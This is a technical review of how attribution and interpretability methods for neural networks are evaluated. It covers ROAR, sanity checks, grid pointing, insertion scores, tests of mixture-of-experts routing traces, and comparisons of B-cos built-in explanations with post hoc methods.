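A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in an ordinary classifier's training data. If the classifier's score falls, the missing pixels may have mattered, or the unfamiliar black patches may have disrupted the network. Steerling-8B avoids this problem for missing words because it was trained on text with words missing.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR. An analyst removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the rest of the image couldn't replace. The paper repeats the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed, which takes a lot of computation.

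Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but the test then measures what a new network can learn without the removed pixels. The original network may have relied on pixels that a new one does not need. The 2018 paper notes that if several features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

Removing pixels can also reveal the class. If an explanation highlights exactly the strokes of a handwritten digit, blacking them out leaves a hole in the shape of that digit, which the new network can learn to recognise. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) measured substantial leaks of this kind for popular methods on real data.

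ROAR favours smooth maps too. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest had no effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy until 70% were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor result for Integrated Gradients and notes that the method satisfies completeness. But scattered removals leave parts of every object visible, so the fine grain of the maps may partly explain these poor results. In the 2021 paper, smoothing alone raised another method's result to the level of Grad-CAM, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) examines the same effect of blurring in detail.

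### Tests with a known answer

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a model's trained weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer, and checks whether the saliency map changes. If the map stays the same, it can't reflect what the model learned. For the function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map.

Passing the test shows very little, since random numbers generated from the weights would also change when the weights do. The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and a variant called guided backpropagation both passed on these images, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

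Grid pointing joins images of different classes into one picture and asks for an explanation of one class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell:

$$\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{cell}} \max(A_p, 0)}{\sum_{p} \max(A_p, 0)}$$

where $A_p$ is the attribution for pixel $p$. An explanation that spreads its scores evenly gets 0.25 on a grid of four images and 0.11 on a grid of nine, the chance levels in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). Böhle and colleagues used a test of this kind for B-cos networks.

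The test assumes that the network bases its score for a class only on the matching cell, but an ordinary network processes the whole grid. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) therefore connects each class output to a single cell, so the other cells can't influence it. Gradient methods score almost perfectly on this version because the gradient for a disconnected cell is zero, but the test doesn't show whether they rank the connected pixels correctly.

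Other researchers design the data so that they know which features determine the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so that only the shape predicts the class. A network can still learn a cue its designers didn't intend, such as one corner of a square. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) therefore separates the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that the two may not match in an imperfectly trained model, and recommends using models with weights set by hand. The correct explanation is then certain, but such models are small and may not behave like trained ones.

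### High insertion scores by another route

Zhang and McMillan, who wrote *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, found out what the insertion score rewards by optimising for it directly. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), looks for a mask $\alpha$ that keeps a set share of the image and gives the class the highest possible score. Each entry of $\alpha$ blends a pixel of the image $x$ with a reference colour $R$. The optimiser minimises

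$$-f_y\big(\alpha \odot x + (1-\alpha)\odot R\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_p - (1-q)P\Big|$$

where $f_y$ is the class score before the softmax, $P$ is the number of pixels and $q$ is the share to replace. The second term holds the mask to the required size. EQO repeats this for five sizes, with each smaller mask inside the next larger one, and averages the masks into one ranking of the pixels.

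The resulting maps have the highest insertion scores of any method in the study, but consist of noisy fragments. To see whether the score depends on the computation behind the original prediction, Zhang and McMillan first find the channels that support that prediction. In the last block of feature maps, they repeatedly switch off whichever channel lowers the class probability most, until the probability has fallen to half. They then measure insertion again with those channels off. If $A$ is the original insertion score and $A_{-S}$ is the new one, the ratio is

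$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

A value near 1 means that the masked images reach the class without the channels that mattered for the original image. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | $\rho$, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | $\rho$, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
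| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| EQO with relaxed ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 |

EQO keeps 79 to 82% of its insertion score without the supporting channels, while the established methods keep less than half of theirs. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels in VGG-16 leaves about 99.5% of the score for nearly every method, so the number of channels switched off doesn't by itself explain the losses.

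A second test starts from a black image and uses EQO to try to make the network predict each of the 999 classes it doesn't already predict. EQO succeeded for 94.7% of the classes with VGG-16 and 97.1% with ResNet-50. A black image contains no evidence for any class, but the reference colour isn't black, so mixing the two through the mask creates a pattern that the network responds to. The shape of the mask can add evidence to a real photograph in the same way.

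The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, changes how the optimiser searches for the mask. At each step it compares every activation with its value on the original image, and cancels any part of the gradient that would move the activation further from that value. If an activation was originally 2 and is now 3, the optimiser may lower it but not raise it. A relaxed version only stops neurons that were inactive on the original image from becoming more active. Neither version alters the model or its forward pass. Both reduced success on black images to about 0.1% and brought $\rho$ into the range of the other methods, while insertion remained higher than for Grad-CAM.

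The two tests detect different faults. A third version of ClipGrad had a normal-looking $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG-16 but still produced the requested class from 95.2% of black images. Zhang and McMillan say that $\rho$ can rank methods but sets no threshold for faithfulness. $\rho$ depends on channels chosen one at a time in a single block, and switching them off can create unnatural internal states. For a vision transformer, a version of the measure based on image patches gave EQO 0.453, about the same as two established methods.

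The result means that insertion alone can't show which path the original image took through the network. Searches for sufficient paths have the same weakness.

### Tests for routing traces

Path-dependent attributions assign scores to input features, so all of these tests apply to them. A routing trace lists internal components, and only some of the tests carry over:

| Test | Use on a routing trace |
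|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Yes, by removing or restoring experts or connections in order of weight |
| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | Yes, by running only the recorded route, or everything except it |
| Infidelity | Only if the trace gives each component a numerical contribution |
| ROAR | No, because a retrained model can form new routes |
| Randomised weights | Yes, but a record read from the model passes almost automatically |
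| Grid pointing | No, because it requires scores for pixels |
| Planted answer | Yes, in a model whose routes people set by hand |

The most direct test removes part of the recorded route. In their strongest example, Ternovtsii and Bilak switched off the expert with the largest weight in one layer while their small model continued "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", and the probability of "brain" fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested a much larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They removed one expert that the router had chosen for prompts about religion and compared the effect with that of removing a similar expert. The probability of religious words differed by 0.26 percentage points between the two removals, with a 95% interval that included zero. Other experts may have compensated, so this doesn't show that the whole route was unimportant.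 Athmaram, Rao and Ma have not yet tested the removal of whole routes.

An experimenter can also force a different route. Athmaram and colleagues did this by adding a constant to the router's score for one chosen expert per layer. Using Ye and colleagues' example, they sent a colon in computer code down the path of a colon in a time of day. This raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. With a path taken from Chinese religious words, English religious words were about seven times as likely as with a random path, though the generated text hardly changed.

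However, forcing a route can exaggerate its normal effect. The constant gave the chosen expert a weight of about 0.96, while an expert that ranks first naturally gets about 0.42. With the weight set to 0.42, religious words were still about 3.5 times as likely as in the unaltered model (95% interval 1.4 to 9.8), but with an equal share of 0.125 the effect disappeared. As with Ternovtsii and Bilak's steering, removing the route is still necessary to show whether the model normally relies on it.

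A third approach copies the route from another input. Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, had nine mixture-of-experts models judge steps in mathematical solutions. Each problem had one correct solution and one with an error. The margin $M$ is the model's preference for "incorrect" over "correct". Du and colleagues swapped the router scores between the two solutions and measured

$$T = \tfrac12\big(\Delta M_{\text{correct}} - \Delta M_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

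where the two terms are the changes in the margin for the correct and the wrong solution. A positive $T$ seems to show that the route carries the judgment. But suppose the margins are −1 and +1 and the swap simply disrupts the model, so that both become 0. Then $T$ is 1, although nothing about correctness has passed between the solutions.

Their second measure, $D$, avoids this. They keep one solution as the input, insert router scores first from a wrong step and then from a correct step of another problem, and subtract the second margin from the first. Disruption alone affects both runs, so it cancels out. When Du and colleagues replaced the scores in all layers, $T$ was positive for all nine models, but $D$ was clearly positive for only one. Replacing the model's full internal signal in a single layer gave a clearly positive $D$ for eight, so the test could detect information about correctness.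 Simple classifiers could also predict correctness from the router scores of all eight models tested. A routing trace can therefore contain information about an answer and affect that answer without the effect depending on the information.

Any of these interventions needs a comparison with a random change of equal size. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, ran the same questions with and without a worked example in the prompt. They split the change in each expert layer's output exactly into two parts:

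$$\underbrace{\sum_j (g'_j - g_j)\,E_j(h)}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{\sum_j g'_j\,\big(E_j(h') - E_j(h)\big)}_{\text{content}}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are the gates and hidden state without the example, and $g'$ and $h'$ are those with it. They say the split is an identity and therefore "not a claim on its own". So they inserted the routing part into three models, which changed 3.1 to 4.0% of the predicted words. Random vectors of the same length reproduced 58 to 74% of that effect. Most of it came from the size of the disturbance, and a study without the random control would have credited the route with all of it.

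Equal size can mean an equal number of components, equal total weight or an equal change to the internal signal. A random component that carries no signal is too weak a comparison under all three definitions. Athmaram and colleagues matched their control experts by frequency of use and, separately, by output length. Engmann and colleagues compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked experts among those the router had chosen for the same word, so both were in use.

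A trace should also help someone predict which change to the input will flip the route. In the model with a hard switch, someone who knows that the routing margin is 1 can correctly predict that the route flips if $x_1$ falls by 1 or more. They couldn't predict this from the contributions alone. In a deep network the prediction is harder, because a change to the input also changes the hidden state that the router reads.

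Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer a suitable score for such predictions. An observer predicts a model's answers to slightly altered questions, first without an explanation and then with one. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the two accuracies, the normalised gain is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to explanations that language models wrote about their own answers, and found gains of 11 to 37%. They took the altered questions from real records that differed in at most two features, which keeps the inputs natural. To test a routing trace, the observer would predict whether a particular expert choice changes when the input is altered. If seeing the routing margins raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, it would remove half of the observer's errors, a gain of 0.5. The test should include many inputs that change the choice,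 since otherwise an observer could do well by always predicting no change.

Predicting flips correctly doesn't show that the route affects the output. Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, simulated storing OLMoE's attention data at low precision, which sent some words to different experts. The changed routes caused about 31% of the resulting damage, or 23% in a repeat that Gu had registered in advance. The rest came from the loss of precision itself. A complete test of a trace would therefore compare the output after each flip with the output after the same input change with the original route kept in place.

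## Built-in and post hoc explanations compared

A built-in explanation usually comes with its own model. When researchers report that one outperforms Integrated Gradients, they have often tested the built-in explanation on a redesigned network and Integrated Gradients on an ordinary one. The redesigned network may be easier to explain, in which case Integrated Gradients would also score higher on it.

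Separating the two effects takes four scores, because each network needs both kinds of explanation. Let $R$ and $O$ stand for scores on the redesigned and the ordinary network, with $b$ for the built-in explanation and $p$ for the post hoc one. The lead that papers usually report then splits into two parts:

$$R_b - O_p = (R_b - R_p) + (R_p - O_p)$$

The first bracket compares two explanations of the same network. The second measures how much the post hoc method gains from the redesign alone. The remaining score, $O_b$, shows whether the built-in readout has any advantage on an ordinary network.

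Researchers can compute $O_b$ for an ordinary network, which has no built-in explanation. *OMENN* (Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues, 2024) holds the gates and attention weights of an unmodified image network at their recorded values and multiplies its layers into a single matrix. It adds an input channel of ones to carry the biases, so the pixel scores sum exactly to the class score. An exact sum therefore doesn't require redesigning the network, and any advantage of a redesign must be something other than exactness.

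### Image classifiers

B-cos networks, whose units respond strongly only when their weights point in the same direction as the input, have the most complete set of scores. Böhle and colleagues tested them by grid pointing, which measures how much of the positive attribution for a class falls on the matching image in a grid. They used 500 grids and ran the post hoc methods on both kinds of network. The missing score comes from Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, who applied the built-in readout to an ordinary ResNet-18. On a grid of nine images, where an even spread would get 11%, the four scores are:

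| Network | Built-in readout | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| B-cos ResNet-18 | 86.9% | 52.9% |

Of the 64-point lead, 34 points come from the explanation and 30 from the network. The readout does slightly worse than Integrated Gradients on the ordinary network, so its advantage appears only after training has aligned the weights with the images. The table combines results from two papers, but their tests seem comparable, since Arya and colleagues measured 87.4% for the B-cos network.

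The pattern holds for larger networks. For ResNet-50, the built-in explanation scored 90.2%, while Integrated Gradients scored 57.5% on the B-cos version and 26.9% on the ordinary one. Across eleven convolutional designs, the built-in explanation led by 26 to 49 points on the same B-cos network. The lead was 19 points for a mid-sized vision transformer tested on grids of four images.

Böhle and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM, LIME and several gradient methods on two of the designs. The built-in explanation beat them all, whether they were applied to the B-cos or the ordinary version of each network. Grad-CAM also did well, so the margin over Integrated Gradients probably overstates the built-in explanation's lead over the best post hoc method. However, Grad-CAM explains only part of the network and produces much coarser maps. Every post hoc method except Grad-CAM scored higher on the B-cos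 versions than on the ordinary ones.

Grid pointing suits this design in two ways. It ignores negative contributions, and Böhle and colleagues had adjusted the training targets so that the networks would rely on positive evidence. Grid pointing can also penalise an accurate explanation of an ordinary network, because the network itself may respond to the wrong cells. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that small contributions from other cells may be faithful even though the test penalises them.

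Arya and colleagues show how much a readout's score depends on the network by applying the same readout to several versions of one design. They converted a trained ResNet-18 to the B-cos design and fine-tuned it. The readout scored 47.2% on grid pointing when the converted network kept its biases and 87.6% when it had none. The two networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 71.2% and 71.5%. Across all the designs they tried, conversion raised the readout's score by 33 to 71 points.

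Their comparison with post hoc methods is less complete, because they ran those methods only on the ordinary networks. The accuracy figures also need some care, because the converted ResNet-18 was more accurate than the original, which had 69.6%, but had received up to 90 more epochs of training. A ResNet-50 that had already been trained for longer fell from 80.9% to 77.3% when converted.

They also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The built-in explanation located objects better than Grad-CAM did on the original CLIP. But the best results came from explaining a weighted average of internal features, with the most weight on those most similar to the text prompt. That average isn't the image representation CLIP uses, so part of the gain comes from explaining a different output.

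### Text classifiers

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once, and trained it to classify news topics, film reviews and hate speech. They measured comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted probability after masking the highest-ranked words. The table gives the best post hoc method in each case:

| Dataset | Post hoc, ordinary BERT | Post hoc, B-cos BERT | Built-in, B-cos BERT |
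|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.16 | 57.99 | 64.22 |
| IMDB | 58.29 | 70.05 | 75.33 |
| HateXplain | 44.86 | 44.93 | 59.66 |

Wang and colleagues report that B-cos explanations lead the best post hoc methods on ordinary models by an average of 14.63 points. About 8.7 points of that lead remain when both explanations describe the same B-cos model, and the other 5.9 come from the change of model. The 8.7 may still be too high, because the post hoc method DecompX has no scores on B-cos BERT. On ordinary BERT, DecompX had the best score for AG News and tied for the best on HateXplain.

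The converted model was easier to explain with some post hoc methods but not others. LIME improved on all three datasets, from 51.45 to 70.05 on IMDB for example, whereas a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling fell from 58.29 to 35.95. Whether the redesign appears to help post hoc explanation therefore depends on which method is tested.

The two models also behave differently. B-cos BERT was 4.2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary BERT on IMDB and about one point less accurate on the other datasets. In HateXplain, 49% of the test posts containing the word "black" are labelled toxic. Ordinary BERT classified 53% of these posts as toxic and B-cos BERT 57%, which suggests that B-cos BERT relied more on that single word. A model that depends on a few words loses more confidence when those words are masked, so its comprehensiveness can be higher even if the explanation is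 no better. Scoring a random ranking of the words on each model would show how large this effect is.

A second test joined texts from different classes and checked where the positive attribution fell, much like grid pointing. The built-in explanation scored highest on AG News and HateXplain. On IMDB it scored 70.27, slightly below the 71.29 for Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT, although Wang and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently more faithful than post hoc ones.

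The built-in explanation was at least nine times as fast as the post hoc methods in the timing test and needed at most an eighth of the memory.

### Graph networks

Groß and colleagues built B-cos graph networks and tested whether explanations find the nodes that determine the class. In the first dataset, each random graph has a house shape or a ring of five nodes attached. In the second, each molecule has an attached benzene ring with two halogen atoms, and the class depends on which halogen it is and the positions of the two atoms. The third consists of handwritten digits converted into graphs of image patches. Each explanation is limited to the number of nodes in the correct answer. Its score is the number of nodes it shares with the correct answer divided by the total number of distinct nodes in the two sets.

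| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Integrated Gradients | GSAT | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House or ring | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Molecules | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Digits | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

GNNExplainer is a post hoc method that searches for a mask over each graph's edges. GSAT has a built-in explanation because it selects edges before predicting, yet it scores far below Integrated Gradients on the molecules. Building an explanation into a network therefore doesn't guarantee a better score, and the advantage in this table is specific to the B-cos design.

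The table can't show how much of that advantage comes from the network, because Groß and colleagues ran both post hoc methods only on ordinary graph networks. The B-cos network was also the most accurate of the three on the digits, at 93% against about 90% for the others, so it may have learned the intended pattern better. The B-cos network was less accurate than the ordinary network on two chemical datasets without a known answer.

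Groß and colleagues note that agreement with a known answer measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and they base their claim of faithfulness on the exact sum. A network may need only three of the house's five nodes to tell it from a ring, so a faithful explanation need not rank the other two above nodes elsewhere. If it included those three nodes and two from elsewhere, it would share three nodes with the correct answer out of seven in total and score only 0.43.

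### Removing parts from invented birds

A group that had not designed B-cos networks ran an earlier test based on interventions. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They randomly removed parts from the birds in half of the training images, so a bird without a beak was familiar to the networks. At test time they removed one part at a time and measured the change in the class score. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between these changes and the importance that an explanation gives to each part, the score is

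$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

so 0.5 means no relationship. Three post hoc methods scored as follows on ordinary networks:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Among the built-in explanations, BagNet scored 0.76, B-cos 0.69 and ProtoPNet 0.24. BagNet classifies small patches of the image and adds up the evidence. ProtoPNet compares patches with examples from the training images, and about a quarter of the patches it highlighted didn't overlap any part of the bird.

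The B-cos network is a modified ResNet-50, so the closest comparison is with the first column, where it leads Integrated Gradients by 0.10. In rank correlation, that is 0.38 against 0.18, a much smaller gap than in grid pointing. Replacing ResNet-50 with VGG-16 raises Grad-CAM's score by 0.20, so the choice between two ordinary networks can matter more than the redesign did. A post hoc method also has the highest score.

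Tests that remove one part at a time also suit some network designs better than others. BagNet processes small patches largely independently, so removing a beak should change its output by roughly the beak's contribution. In a network that combines parts, the effect of removing the beak also depends on the wings and tail. Hesse and colleagues suggest that BagNet's independent processing may explain its high overall score, and they acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately.

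Hesse and colleagues didn't run post hoc methods on the B-cos network or BagNet, so $R_p$ is missing again. The B-cos network was also a slightly worse classifier, with 96% accuracy against 100% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Removing a background object noticeably lowered the B-cos network's class score in 13% of cases, which almost never happened with the ordinary network. Hesse and colleagues also tested their own network, X-DNN, which has no biases, but its score of 0.60 gives little reason to suspect that they chose the test to favour it.

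### Rankings that change with the removal method

IDSDS, a 2024 benchmark, applies the same idea to photographs from ImageNet. It divides each image into a grid of 16 patches, deletes one patch at a time, and compares the patches' ranking by measured effect with the explanation's ranking. The deletions are "in-domain", meaning that the altered images should resemble the network's training images. On ResNet-50, the published rank correlation is 0.196 for Integrated Gradients and 0.255 for a variant of the method, so both rankings are better than chance but agree only weakly with the measured effects.

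Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, reproduced both figures to within 0.003 and then examined what happens when the test removes features in a different way. One of the methods in the study simply removes each bird part and records the change in the output. DECAF, the method that the paper proposes, gradually reveals the original image and the altered one and adds up the differences along the way. The table gives average rank correlations for three network designs on the FunnyBirds images:

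| Method | Test removes parts in the same way | Test uses other replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and record | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| DECAF, nine steps | 0.79 | 0.41 |

The simple method does well in the first column because it makes almost the same measurement as the test. In the second column, the test fills the removed region by extending the surrounding picture or inserting background texture, and the methods' ranking reverses. Neither method's scores are wrong for the kind of removal it used, so the reversal means that a claim about "the importance of the beak" is incomplete without specifying what replaces the beak.

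The ranking of post hoc methods from other researchers also changes between tests. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from many partly deleted images, had the highest score on IDSDS (0.447), where it uses the same deletions as the test. On the birds with other replacements, it scored 0.299, just below RISE at 0.302, although RISE scored only 0.179 on IDSDS. Some of this change may be because the two tests use different image datasets.

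Lei You tested only post hoc methods, but the result is also relevant to built-in explanations. The text comparison masks words and the bird comparison removes parts, but neither tests whether built-in explanations keep their lead over post hoc methods under another kind of change.

### What the comparisons cover

For B-cos networks, the built-in explanation outperformed the post hoc methods applied to the same network, both in the image tests and in the masking tests on text. This is reasonable evidence that the built-in explanation is better at what those tests measure. It is much weaker evidence that built-in explanations are better in general, given the results for GSAT and ProtoPNet.

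The people who proposed or extended the B-cos design ran all the comparisons on grids, texts and graphs, and the image and text papers share authors. Designers naturally choose tests that reflect their goals, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong. Another group's bird test, which compared explanations with the effects of interventions, showed a much smaller lead than grid pointing did.

All these comparisons test explanations that score parts of a classifier's input, and none covers routing traces or language models that generate text. But the test of the scratchpad ledger applied both built-in and post hoc explanations to the same language models, and the gradient predicted the effects of earlier writes better than the built-in record did.

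### A fair test

A fairer experiment could use short service requests that each contain a priority mark, a date and an amount. If a request is marked "urgent", the date determines which of two departments handles it. Otherwise, the amount does. An attribution with fixed gates may not capture the mark's role as a switch, so the test has to include changes to the mark.

Researchers would train an ordinary network and a redesigned one from the same starting weights, on the same requests and for the same number of steps. Some training requests would have blank fields, so that requests with fields removed would resemble the training data. Before explaining any decisions, they would test the networks by changing fields in new requests, and keep only networks that follow the rule, because a network can be accurate and still have learned a shortcut.

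To control for model quality, a comparison would use saved versions of the networks from different points in training, matched for equal accuracy and similar confidence. Each design should have at least ten training runs. In the bird test, retraining a network changed the overall explanation score by up to 0.039, while using five times as many test images changed it by at most 0.009. More training runs are therefore a better use of computing power than more test inputs.

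The researchers would then produce both kinds of explanation for each network, computing the ordinary network's built-in readout as in *OMENN*. They would publish one set of interventions in advance, such as blanking each field or replacing its value. Another team would withhold a second set until the explanations were final, such as swapping fields between two requests or rewording a date. Without this second set, a method could win by measuring the effects of the published interventions beforehand.

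For a blanked field, an explanation's contribution implies a change $\hat\Delta_j$ in the class score, which the researchers can compare with the actual change $\Delta_j$:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_j (\hat\Delta_j - \Delta_j)^2}{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}$$

A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that always predicts no change scores 0. The division matters because one network's class scores may change much more than another's. Rank correlation can be used for the other interventions, with a random ranking on each network as the baseline.

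The same requests could test a routing trace. Researchers would set a router by hand to send urgent requests to one pair of experts and the rest to another, so the correct route would be known. They would then rank the same experts in the same network twice, once by their recorded weights and once by a post hoc score such as the gradient times the expert's output. The published intervention would bar each chosen expert in turn, and the hidden one would force a request through the other pair.

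If the built-in explanation still outperformed the post hoc explanation when both were applied to the redesigned network and tested with the hidden interventions, its advantage could not come from an easier model or a familiar test. If it did better only when the post hoc explanation was applied to the ordinary network, the advantage would come from the redesign, and users of the redesigned network could choose either explanation.
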